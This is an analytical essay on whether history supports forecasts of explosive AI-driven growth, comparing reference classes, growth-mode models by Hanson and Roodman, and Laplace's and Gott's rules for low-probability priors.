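When Wiblin raised the general objection in 80,000 Hours' interview with Shulman, he also mentioned one reply, that the present would look insane to a visitor from 500 years ago. Shulman added that change has also sped up. World output once took something like a thousand years to double and now takes a couple of decades. Given that history, he said, it would be surprising if this were "the end of the line", especially when living things show that much faster copying and much more efficient computing are possible.

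Past transitions would have seemed strange beforehand, but this is weak support by itself because it supports every strange prediction equally. Someone from 1500 would have found both the telephone and the flying carpet absurd. Shulman's other argument is stronger because it gives a reason to expect a particular change. He asked Wiblin to consider "the magnitude of the hammer". If AI could do the work of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs, the number of workers in these roles would grow from millions to billions and then trillions. The arrival of early humans transformed the biosphere, and industry transformed society. If a change in the workforce on this scale left economic growth unchanged, that would also need explaining.

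Shulman also gave smaller precedents for rapid expansion. One maize seed yields hundreds after a single season, so farmers could switch the whole world to a new variety within a year or so. American arms production grew enormously during the Second World War, and companies such as Tesla and Amazon have grown by 30% or even 50% a year. Wiblin doubted the comparison with companies because a company can hire trained people and buy equipment from the surrounding economy, which an entire economy cannot do. Shulman replied that AI would remove the need to train people, and that Tesla and Amazon had to build new factories and warehouses. His reply only partly answers Wiblin, because the machines and materials for those factories still came from outside the company.

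The hammer argument still depends on AI replacing skilled workers cheaply, and a sceptic who doubts that premise will remain sceptical about the conclusion.

### What people could have known about farming

Farming is the earliest transition that people could in principle have predicted. Archaeologists often used to describe it as a deliberate invention that people adopted quickly. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* (Spengler, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that scholars still disagree, but that opinion has moved towards a slow and unconscious process, in which plants and animals evolved under the influence of people who had no plan to change them. Supporters of this account think domestication would have been inconceivable to the people who brought it about. The archaeological record fits a slow process. According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, people may have cultivated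 wild plants for thousands of years before the plants changed, and the new traits could then take thousands more to become fixed.

The early results of farming were not impressive either. Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive*, estimated that foraging produced about 50% more calories per hour of work than growing the first farmers' cereals. Bowles told the Santa Fe Institute (2011) that farming "wasn't a better mouse trap", and he attributes its early success more to social, military and demographic advantages than to productivity.

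*Spread of the cycles* attributes the shift to farming to rising population density. Where people are few, foraging yields more for each hour of work than farming does. As density rises, each extra hour of foraging yields less, while an extra hour of farming yields about the same as long as there is plenty of land to clear. Beyond some density, people get more by spending some of their time farming. Some groups did go back to foraging. But farming began independently at least six to ten times, which suggests that it was not a fluke once conditions were right. Someone who understood the causes might have expected the change.

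But a forager who compared the two ways of life would have had good evidence that farming was worse. To foresee cities, this person would have had to realize that farming could produce less food per hour of work but much more per acre, and that the extra food would support far more people. The case partly supports the critics, because the best evidence of the day pointed away from an enormous change. But it gives them no known example of someone rejecting a correct prediction, since no one is known to have predicted what farming would lead to. The change also took thousands of years, so a forecaster who expected each century to resemble the one before would rarely have been badly wrong.

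### Why economists expected growth to end

The Industrial Revolution is a better test, because capable people wrote at length about whether growth would continue. In *Energy and the English Industrial Revolution*, the historian Wrigley remarks that an ordinary person in 1790s England would have known about the revolution in France but would have been astonished to hear of one at home. The phrase "industrial revolution" became common only towards the end of the nineteenth century, as Wrigley notes in a later chapter, *The classical economists* (2016). Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo knew that England had grown richer over the previous two centuries and understood how markets and specialization had helped, but all three ruled out prolonged rapid growth.

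The classical economists reasoned that production requires labour, capital and land, and that only labour and capital can increase. Land supplied food, wool, leather and the wood that heated furnaces and kilns, so every industry competed for it. A growing country had to farm poorer soil or work its good soil harder. Either way, each additional worker and pound of capital produced less than the one before, until growth stopped. Better techniques could delay this but not prevent it. Ricardo thought that "the laws of nature" made the decline in profits permanent. Smith expected that in a country which had acquired its "full complement of riches", wages would barely keep the population at a constant size. Some historians doubt that the economists meant this end state as a forecast, since they placed it so far in the future.

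Coal provided heat without taking up forest, so the amount that plants grew in a year no longer limited production. For Wrigley, the main puzzle about the industrial revolution is why growth did not stop, as it always had before, rather than how it began.

This history is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Critics of status quo priors would point out that the economists' forecast agreed with all past experience and was still wrong. But the forecast was also a good first-principles argument, with clear premises about land and a conclusion that followed from them. It failed because one premise, that heat and materials must come from living things, was ceasing to be true while the economists were writing. A modern argument that research productivity must fall, or that machines must soon outnumber workers, could fail in the same way.

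The historian Thomas Macaulay made a famous successful prediction that relied more on the historical record. In 1830 he imagined the Britain of 1930 with fifty million people, better fed and housed than the English of his day, and with machines of a still undiscovered kind in every house. He added that many people would think this prediction insane. The British Isles had about 49 million people in 1930. Macaulay's main argument was that people had been predicting ruin for two centuries while the country kept getting richer. He also had an easier task than Smith, who published in 1776, because steam railways were already running by 1830.

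### An observer who is asked once a century

Contrary to the critics' assumption, a good standard could have rejected the past transitions. Suppose an observer estimates, at the start of each century, the probability that it will contain a transition. The observer does this for 3,000 centuries, about as long as our species has existed, and always answers "1 in 1,500". Exactly two of the centuries contain a transition. These stand for farming and industry, if we pretend that farming arrived within a single century.

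This observer is perfectly calibrated, because a probability of 1/1,500 on each of 3,000 occasions implies two transitions, and two happened. Yet before each one, the observer said that it was almost certainly not coming. If giving a claim a very low probability counts as rejecting it, this observer rejected both transitions. An observer who said 10% each time would have been more accurate on those two occasions, but would have expected 300 transitions.

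Suppose that evidence of a mechanism, such as a demonstration of what brains can do, appears before both transitions and before 1 in 500 of the ordinary centuries. Its likelihood ratio is then 500, which raises the observer's odds from 1:1,499 to 500:1,499, a probability of 500/1,999, or 25%. Counting gives the same answer. The 2,998 ordinary centuries produce about six false alarms, so the evidence appears in eight centuries and a transition follows in two of them. In every other century the observer can rule out a transition, because in this example none comes without this evidence.

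The scoring rule described earlier shows how much each policy costs:

| How the observer forecasts | Probability given just before each transition | Total penalty over 3,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 1,500 | 0.07% | 17 |
| Always 1 in 10 | 10% | 320 |
| Always zero | 0% | Infinite |
| Starts at 1 in 1,500 and updates on evidence of a mechanism | 25% | 4.5 |

The low prior does well, and it does much better when the observer also listens to arguments. The example refutes the rule that no argument short of proof may raise the probability. In the eight centuries with evidence of a mechanism, an observer who followed that rule would still estimate the probability at 1 in 1,500. The true frequency in those centuries was 1 in 4, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of 375.

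A sceptic can therefore keep a low prior and ask for a great deal of evidence. A prior of 1 in 1,500 requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,500 to reach even odds and about 13,500 to reach 90%. Thorstad's standard is compatible with this, as long as some set of reasons could be enough.

### Hindsight, false alarms and foresight

A defender of the status quo prior can object that the critics chose their cases after the fact. Anyone who searches all of history can find events that a given rule would have gotten wrong. People who know how things turned out are also poor judges of what was foreseeable. *Hindsight Bias* (Yudkowsky, Nesov and colleagues) describes experiments in which people judged an event much more likely to have been foreseeable once they knew it had happened. Telling them to avoid this error made little or no difference. A modern reader who thinks that a clever forager should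 have seen cities coming is probably making the same error.

Hindsight can also mislead in the other direction. In *Why is the Future So Absurd?* (2007), Yudkowsky argued that it makes past changes look like natural steps towards a normal present, so people forget how outlandish those changes would once have seemed. The transitions were harder to predict than they look now, and they would also have been more shocking. The complaint about selection applies to anyone who uses the transitions to show that wild predictions usually come true. The observer example avoids this problem by counting the 2,998 centuries in which nothing happened.

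Another reply is that people forget the false alarms. In the example, six of the eight warnings came to nothing, but a history of the period would probably mention only the other two. Hanson gave a possible real case during the debate. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help people make still better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart never said that the team would overtake the rest of the world, but someone could have argued from this feedback loop that it would. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that good tools depend on thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison between a computer mouse and an AI that improves itself "flabbergasting".

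False alarms weaken an argument without necessarily making it worthless. Finding out how much they weaken it requires a list of past predictions chosen without regard to how they turned out. During the debate, Yudkowsky wondered how causal arguments had done in the past when they conflicted with simple extrapolation, and he found it hard to think of a single historical case. This is a weakness in the argument from past transitions, which offers several examples of enormous change but hardly any of someone who predicted such a change from its causes and was wrongly ignored.

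Yudkowsky also admits that he might have missed the importance of the first replicator. He might have admired the new idea of a thing that copies itself and still expected it to "hit the walls of the tidal pool and stop". If the leading advocate of causal modelling would have failed on his own best example, that example does not show that the method works.

Failing to think of an argument is different from dismissing one that somebody has already made, and the dispute over extraordinary evidence is about how to respond to existing arguments. Yudkowsky's imaginary observer also had no concept of natural selection and had never seen a transition, whereas people today know about both. And Yudkowsky thinks that in a truly new situation, causal reasoning can support only "loose, qualitative conclusions", and only when the considerations strongly favor one side. For example, he is confident that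 engineers who thought a million times faster would speed up technology, but he does not say by how much. This modesty makes his position easier to defend, but it also makes the argument much weaker support for a specific forecast, such as a world economy that doubles every few months.

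## Which part of history counts as the precedent

A forecaster who relies on the past still has to decide how much of it to use. Growth in the leading economies has been steady for about two centuries, but over ten thousand years it has sped up enormously. Two people who both trust the outside view can therefore expect very different futures.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson uses as much history as possible. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he modelled total human economic output over two million years, starting from estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long. For most of that time, the estimates are really of population, because nearly everyone lived close to subsistence and total output rose and fell with the number of people.

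Hanson found that three *growth modes* describe the record well. A growth mode is a long period in which the economy doubles at roughly fixed intervals before shifting to a much faster mode. He added the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison, because a human economy could not begin until some land animal had hands and a large enough brain.

| Growth mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Doublings | Speed-up over the previous mode |
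|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | 16 | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 | About 150 times |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 | About 250 times |
| Industry | About AD 2020 | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 | About 140 times |

The last row looks odd because, in the model, one mode replaces another gradually. Industry replaces the older economy so slowly that it accounts for half of world output only around 2020. The doubling time economists measured when Hanson wrote, about 15 years, was a blend of the older economy's rate and industry's.

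Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that the jump to it would resemble earlier ones. Dividing the current doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the past speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. He estimated the date by counting doublings. If industry lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If it lasted for as many as the growth of brains did, the next mode would arrive in 2072. Hanson found it "hard to escape" the conclusion that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but in the abstract of a later version he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.

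The weaker wording is better because the estimates of the doubling time lie close together, which makes the forecast look more precise than it is. Hanson also fitted a simpler model that adds up four exponential curves, and its average error was almost the same, 1.8% against 1.7%. That model treats the early industrial period, when output doubled every 58 years, as a separate term. Its forecasts for the next doubling time range from about 18 days to 4 years. Two models that fit the past about equally well can therefore give very different forecasts.

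Hanson tested both models by giving them only the data up to 1900. The simpler one predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and output actually grew 37-fold. The model he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth because it placed the arrival of industry forty years too late. These results show that the method can work tolerably once a new mode is under way, but not that it can predict one before anyone has seen it.

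A jump of this size would also need a cause. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson argued that improving a single industry could not be enough, because each is a small part of a modern economy. Human labour is different, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. He therefore thought the most likely cause was a machine that could replace people at most mental tasks, and he guessed that it would be a computer copy of a human brain. He estimated the size of the jump from the growth record, but used an ordinary causal argument to connect it with AI.

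### Why Hanson doubts that one project could take off alone

Yudkowsky feared that a single AI, built by a small project in a basement, could improve itself so fast that it took over the world within weeks. Hanson argued against this scenario from the growth record in his 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity*. The pioneers of each new growth mode gained an advantage, but it seems to have shrunk each time. Britain began the industrial revolution, yet it gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained more relative to everyone else.

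Hanson offered several possible reasons. Fewer generations now pass while the economy doubles, so pioneers have fewer in which to outgrow their rivals before the rivals catch up. People have also become better at sharing information. A factory owner can copy a rival's machine, whereas a useful gene spreads only as its carriers displace other animals. Finally, economies depend more on one another, which makes it hard for a small group to displace the people it trades with. Hanson trusted the growth of sharing and interdependence more than the point about generations, since the length of a generation could change.

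A reader of the post objected that anyone can study a farming method or an industrial machine and copy it, while the owners of an AI can keep its code on their own servers. If the code stayed secret, one of Hanson's main reasons would be much weaker. His trend is also based on a handful of transitions, and nobody measured the pioneers' advantage in the earliest ones.

In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson added an argument from frequency. Dozens of influences on growth have come and gone over the last few million years, but growth has made only three large and lasting jumps, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be a new influence, and most new influences have caused no such jump. Hanson calls the past transitions a "useful if weak" basis for a prior. He can consistently expect another jump at some point while doubting most of the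 proposed causes.

### A class of beliefs that never came true

The LessWrong contributor taw gave beliefs in a coming new world a success rate of zero. Hanson counted events, whereas taw counted beliefs, and both counts could be right. If a real transition comes once in several thousand years and some group announces a new world every decade, nearly all of the announcements will be false even though transitions do happen. The failures show that the mere existence of such a belief is poor evidence for it, but we can learn very little from them about how often the world changes unannounced, which is how farming and industry seem to have arrived.

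The figure of zero is also less decisive than it sounds. If one belief in a hundred were true, a sample of a hundred would still have a 37% chance of containing no true ones. The count also depends on which beliefs are included in the class. Macaulay's forecast of a rich and mechanized Britain came largely true. The rate stays at zero only if we say he was predicting progress and not a new world, and that line is hard to draw without looking at which predictions came true.

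In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, taw acknowledged that someone who thinks hard enough can find a plausible reference class for any desired conclusion, and saw no clear criterion for choosing among them. Climate scientists, for example, belong to the class "mainstream science", which is usually right, but also to "highly politicized science", which taw thought much less reliable. Some of their forecasts also belong with past scientific predictions of doom, which taw thought nearly always wrong. The problem disappears only when people agree on the class in advance, as planners can when they estimate the cost of a public project.

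### Reference class tennis and the parable of Plato

In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky calls this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side answers the other's reference class with another one. He would put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design. In that class, people who expect things to continue much as before end up looking "pathetically overconservative". But he does not think this settles the dispute, because people can pick a class to fit the outcome once they know it. If AI transforms the world from a single laboratory, they will say that it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will compare it to farming, and if nothing happens, to a failed prophecy.

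Yudkowsky had made a related point in an earlier mailing list post, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He wrote that an outside view is available when a statistical paper or an expert can report what happened the last dozen times someone tried almost the same thing. Choosing analogies to support a conclusion doesn't count as an outside view, he wrote, even if the argument is presented in statistical terms.

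In 2008 Yudkowsky turned the complaint into a parable, *The Outside View's Domain*, published directly after Hanson's post. The character Plato argues that sleep comes from waking and waking from sleep, so life must likewise come from death, and our souls must exist in the house of Hades. His opponent Phaecrinon answers that dying and falling asleep are different things. Plato, who has read about the outside view, replies that every manager of a late software project also says that this project is different. He argues that pointing out differences means taking the inside view, which research has shown to be inferior.

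Phaecrinon asks how, in that case, engineers ever landed anything on the Moon, when hardly any arrangement of metal and fuel will do it and they had no earlier landing to learn from. Plato says that we trust engineers' calculations because such calculations have succeeded before. Phaecrinon then states the limits that Yudkowsky had in mind for each method. Detailed calculation works best when people understand every part precisely, and statistics work best when people have done nearly the same task many times and tend to be too optimistic about it. When a process is new and poorly understood, both methods may work poorly, but people who argue about its causes can at least find out what they disagree about, while people who each find a different reference class self-evident have no way to continue.

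The parable ends with Plato pointing out that people who share a method may only be "coming to agreement on folly". An argument that is easier to conduct isn't necessarily more likely to reach the truth.

Hanson replied in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never said his comparison should override every argument about causes. He wrote that the inside and outside views are both valuable, usually about equally. He accepted that people disagree more about which cases to compare when a subject is uncertain, but argued that uncertainty also damages causal reasoning, because a modeller has to pick a few factors and guess their values. He saw no general rule that the inside view becomes relatively more useful as uncertainty grows. Hanson also doubted that Yudkowsky could firmly distinguish deep similarities from superficial ones. A comment addressed to Yudkowsky under *Surface Analogies and Deep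 Causes* similarly argues that a likeness can seem superficial to one person and causal to someone who knows more of the relevant theory.

Hanson is right that ignorance does not support the inside view. The parable misrepresents him somewhat, since economies that grow through new ideas have more in common with each other than death has with sleep. But his original post warned readers to expect "excuses why the next singularity is also an exception". Someone who takes that warning too seriously will dismiss relevant differences along with irrelevant ones, as Plato does in the parable.

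### The weak inside view

Yudkowsky calls his cautious way of reasoning from causes the *weak inside view*. It gives only a rough direction, without dates or growth rates. He would use it to argue against extrapolating a trend when something is about to change the trend's cause. For instance, the steady improvement of computer chips depended partly on how fast human engineers think, so the past trend would be a poor guide once much faster minds designed the chips.

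This is a good reason to distrust a trend, but it is harder to say what to use instead. Computers have long helped to design chips, and their help kept up the pace of progress as the problems got harder. Someone reasoning from causes in 1980 might have predicted an acceleration that never came. In the discussion under taw's post, one participant asked for evidence that the weak inside view does better than chance. Another proposed collecting many past questions, recording what each style of reasoning implied at the time, and checking which was right. Nobody in the discussion could point to such a collection.

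### Infinite population on 13 November 2026

The growth record itself allows a more exact version of the dispute. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to two thousand years of world population:

growth rate = s × y^B, or equivalently dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here y is the population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on population size. If B is zero, the growth rate stays the same and the population grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the percentage growth rate rises as the population grows, which is called hyperbolic growth. The proposed explanation is that a larger population has more inventors, and each invention helps more people because people copy one another.

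Hyperbolic growth has a strange consequence, which is easiest to see when B is 1. Each doubling of the population then doubles the growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next take 50, 25 and 12.5 years. The total never exceeds 200 years, however many doublings there are, so the population becomes infinite by a definite date:

date of infinity = starting date + 1 / (s × B × y₀^B)

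where y₀ is the population at the start. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated Friday, 13 November 2026. The economist David Roodman suspects from the choice of day that they were joking, as he explains in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020).

The forecast went wrong decades before that date. With B at 1, the growth rate in any year is 1 divided by the number of years left, so the forecast implied growth of about 1.7% in 1968, 3.8% in 2000 and 10% in 2016. According to Roodman, population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and then fell by half. The curve fit well until shortly after publication, and if anything it had underestimated growth.

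The equation's important failure is that it predicted population growth would speed up when growth in fact slowed down. The absurd date proves little by itself, because an infinite population was always impossible. For most of history, more people had meant more ideas, and ideas such as better farming had meant more food and therefore more surviving children. In the twentieth century, people in richer countries began to have fewer children, so more ideas no longer led to more people. The equation contained no variable for how many children people wanted. An outside view that fits two thousand years of data can still fail within a decade if the cause behind the data changes.

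### Steady growth and acceleration

Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, returned to the equation with better statistics and with economic output in place of population. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), he set out to challenge an inside view he considered reasonable. On this view, world growth should settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and poorer countries will grow more slowly once they catch up with richer ones. American output per person, which has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, supports this view.

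Roodman's model adds random shocks, so a plague or a lucky invention can move the whole path of history. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, it gives B a value of 0.55, so each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the one before. Most of the data fall near the middle of the model's predicted range. In projections from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10^69.

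That last number holds only if the equation is right. Output cannot actually become infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. Roodman looked for signs of failure by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking how well it predicted the next figure. Compared with these predictions, output was unusually high in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and unusually low at all four data points since 1990. The recent shortfall is large. On the simple curve that reaches infinity in 2047, the growth rate in any year is about 1.8 divided by the number of years left. That comes to 6.5% in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, while the world economy has been growing at about 3%.

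The run of high values in the nineteenth century favours Hanson's picture, in which growth jumps between steady modes rather than speeding up smoothly. Roodman accepts that his model is not flexible enough to fit something as sudden as the industrial revolution. When Hanson fitted a hyperbolic curve to his own longer series, the curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The recent run of low values favours people who expect steady growth.

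He nevertheless thinks that steady growth is the harder of the two patterns to explain. In standard growth models, output can be reinvested in people, machines and research, and increasing all of these together raises output more than proportionally. Growth then speeds up unless the economist assumes that something outside the model grows at a fixed rate. The usual candidate is population, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept rising at much the same pace. Two centuries of steady growth could therefore be a temporary departure from a longer acceleration, or the start of a slowdown. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests and could collapse as well as grow explosively.

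AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* takes no position on whether forecasters should use the long record of acceleration or the shorter record of stagnant growth. That is reasonable if the two records are the only evidence available.

### One explanation for both records

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, tried to explain why the two records differ. Open Philanthropy, which published the report, explains that the question mattered because its researcher Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast that gave about an 80% chance of developing, by 2100, AI that would make the world economy grow by 20–30% a year. If economic history ruled out such growth, the forecast had to be wrong.

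Davidson defines *explosive growth* as growth in world output of more than 30% a year. For ten thousand years, societies could use extra output to support more people, who had more ideas and produced still more output, so growth accelerated. It stopped accelerating after the demographic transition, when birth rates fell as countries became richer and extra output no longer produced extra people. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth*, Davidson adds that ideas get harder to find, so the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth steady. These models therefore predict the lack of acceleration since 1880, but they also predict that growth will accelerate whenever more output brings more workers.

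If AI could do the work of people, more output would again bring more workers, because firms could build them, and the long historical record would be the relevant precedent. If AI could not replace people in most kinds of work, more output would still not bring more workers, and the last 150 years would be the better guide.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examined how robust this argument is. Both worked at the research group Epoch AI. They started from a model with two inputs that investment can increase, namely technology and a stock of capital that includes AI workers. Let r be the long-run percentage gain in technology from 1% more research, and k the percentage gain in output from 1% more capital. Growth is hyperbolic if

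r + k > 1

One estimate of r for the American economy is about 0.32, a low figure that already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With that r, growth would be hyperbolic for any k above 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers would double output, k is 1, well above that threshold. As in Ord's model, falling research productivity would not by itself prevent acceleration.

Erdil and Besiroglu also considered a case in which technology does not improve at all. They estimated that computing hardware able to match one human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, growth would exceed 30% a year if society invested at least 20% of its output, as Western countries have done. The calculation assumes that AI software could be as efficient as the brain, which nobody can infer from growth data.

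Their paper then considers nine objections. Governments could restrict AI, though they would generally have to cooperate worldwide for a long time to prevent explosive growth. Land, energy or other inputs could run short. People might prefer goods and services that other people provide. Some essential tasks could resist automation and limit growth in the rest of the economy. Erdil and Besiroglu found that many of the objections came without numbers, so it was unclear whether they would limit growth to 5% a year or to 50%. But they considered several of them credible, and they warned that their own argument applies economic models far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

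They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By their account, Davidson tentatively gave explosive growth a 30% chance if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both estimates are far from the near-certainty in Roodman's model and the near-zero probability implied by taw's reference class. Both are also mostly inside views, because their authors used history to choose and check a theory of growth, then forecast from that theory.

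### Whether any principle picks the class

A large sample is valuable when its cases are alike. Choosing the class with the most cases would favour thousands of ordinary years over a few transitions, but most of those years came from economies that could not build their own workers. They are strong evidence about next year but much weaker evidence about a year in which firms could build workers.

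Another rule is to prefer the narrowest class. A commenter on taw's post recommended keeping only the cases that belong to all the proposed classes. That works for bridges and railways, but it leaves no cases for a machine that can replace most human labour.

Good predictions could also give us reason to trust a reference class. Hanson and Roodman both checked their models against data the models had not used, which taw did not do, and the results count against a smooth acceleration since 1990. But these tests mostly measure how well a model predicts ordinary periods, and the curve that von Foerster and his colleagues drew would have passed one in 1960.

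The best available rule is to choose cases in which the same causes were at work. It explains why a student's past essays predict the next one and why population stopped following its curve. It also explains why farming, which changed how much people could produce, is a better precedent for AI than a failed prophecy, which changed only what people believed. But applying the rule requires knowing the causes, so the outside view can't replace an argument about how AI would affect growth. Whether to use two centuries or ten thousand years of history as the precedent depends mainly on whether machines will be able to replace human workers.

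Forecasters who are unsure which reference class is the right precedent can give each a weight and take the average. Suppose, for illustration, that the record of steady growth implies a 1% chance of explosive growth this century and the longer record implies 50%. A forecaster who gives the longer record a weight of only one in five arrives at about 11%. To get below 2%, the forecaster would have to be about 98% sure that the longer record is irrelevant. A class deserves weight only to the extent that there is some reason to think its causes will operate again, since anyone can invent a class with a high success rate.

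## How low the starting probability should be

A forecaster who has chosen a reference class still needs a rule for turning its record into a probability. Simple counting doesn't work well, because the events have happened at most once or twice. Laplace and the astrophysicist Richard Gott each proposed a rule for such cases. Applying them shows how much of a low prior comes from the record and how much from assumptions.

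### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on every one of the past n days. Three sunrises in three days would not justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the days so far. Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that before the first day all values of this chance between 0 and 1 were equally probable.

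His answer can be derived without calculus. Drop a marker at random on a line that runs from 0 to 1, and let its position stand for the unknown chance of success. Each trial is another random point on the line, and it succeeds if it lands to the left of the marker. After n trials there are n + 1 points on the line, counting the marker. The next point is equally likely to take any of the n + 2 places in their order. If s trials have succeeded, s + 1 of those places lie to the left of the marker. Therefore:

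chance that the next trial succeeds = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After three sunrises in three days, it gives a 4/5 chance of a fourth. If something has never happened in n trials, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that it happens at least once in the next m trials.

The rule requires the underlying chance to be the same in every trial. Anyone using it also has to decide when the record starts and how long one trial lasts. These choices are easy for sunrises, but for changes in human history they largely determine the answer.

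### Gott's rule

Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* that Gott assumed his visit came at no special time, which gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end, a third as long. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

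The general rule is:

chance that a thing lasts at least x times its present age again = 1 / (1 + x)

If a thing has lasted n years, the chance that it ends within the next m years is m/(n + m), so it has a 50% chance of doubling its present age and a 5% chance of lasting another 19 times as long. Laplace's result for an event that has never happened is nearly the same.

The rule gives a 90-year-old woman a 50% chance of living to 180. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) explains that the rule's forecasts, which seem to need almost no information, require a prior that gives the same probability to a total lifetime of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years and so on. Without some such prior, the paper remarks, we should not be able to "learn something from nothing". Caves showed in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008) that assuming we observe something at an ordinary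 moment is compatible with any prior about its lifetime, so the assumption can't justify Gott's prior.

For a person's lifespan, a life table is a much better prior than Gott's rule. Nobody has a life table for world economies, so Gott's rule may be a reasonable way to express ignorance about them. Applied to two centuries of industrial growth, it gives a one in three chance that the pattern ends within the next century, whether in stagnation, collapse, or faster growth.

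### One question on several clocks

Suppose someone asks how likely the coming century is to contain a transition as large as farming or industry. Laplace's rule gives very different answers depending on when the count begins:

| Start of the record | Transitions so far | Centuries so far | Calculation | Chance in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human species | 2 | 3,000 | 3/3,002 | 0.1% |
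| Farming | 1 | 100 | 2/102 | 2% |
| Industry | 0 | 2 | 1/4 | 25% |

Although nobody disputes the history, the starting probability rises 250-fold from the first row to the last, because the denominator falls about 750-fold and the numerator falls only threefold.

The 25% comes mostly from Laplace's assumptions. With no record at all, his rule gives 50%, and two quiet centuries only halve that. The rule in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Another common prior adds half of each, which lowers the answer to 17%. Applying Laplace's rule to 200 single years instead of two centuries raises it to 33%. These changes hardly affect the first row, which has plenty of data. But most of that data comes from small bands of foragers, and it's doubtful that their centuries are trials of the same kind as ours.

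We can also apply the rule to the number of people who have lived instead of the number of years. In the discussion under MacAskill's *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), Ord points out that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. If each person is equally likely to set off a transition, the coming century counts as roughly a twentieth of human history so far. If we divide the past into 20 blocks with equal numbers of people, two of the blocks contain a transition, so the chance of a transition in the next block is 3/22, or about 14%.

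If the chance of a discovery in a given period depends on how much research is done, it is higher when research grows faster. If research effort doubled every 20 years, the next 20 years would contain as much research as all of the past. Gott's rule, applied to the amount of research instead of years, would then give a 50% chance of a discovery that no one has yet made within those 20 years.

Using output as the clock gives the most extreme result. At 3% annual growth, the world would produce over ten times as much in the next century as in all of history. If every unit of output had the same chance of causing a transition, another one in that century would be almost certain. But this clock fits the past badly, because most output so far came after the industrial revolution and brought no further transition. Doublings of output fit better. Hanson's three growth modes contain about 26 doublings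 and two transitions, and at the current rate output would double about four more times in the next century. Laplace's rule then gives about a 35% chance of another transition in that time.

Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that we can properly define what it means to be typical in space, but not in time. For example, the typical way of life depends on whether we count centuries or people, since most centuries of our species' existence passed before farming began, but most people lived after.

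The causes of change still give some reason to prefer one clock to another. Defending 0.1% requires believing that a century with eight billion people and organized research is no more likely to produce a transition than a century with a few million foragers, which is hard to believe if transitions depend on people having ideas. The 2% figure has a milder version of the same problem. A forecaster who weighted the table's three rows equally would arrive at 9%, nearly all of it from the row with the least data.

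### A short history of trying

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used the same approach to estimate when researchers would build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that no one had yet built AGI.

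By 2020, researchers had tried and failed to build AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a chance of 16/81, or about 20%, that it would arrive in the next 16 years. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%. Anyone who knows that ambitious research projects usually take a long time should start with a much lower probability.

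Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50% with a *first-trial probability*, the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. If this is 1/N, and the record still includes one imaginary success, then after n failures:

chance of success in the next year = 1 / (N + n)

chance of success in the next m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

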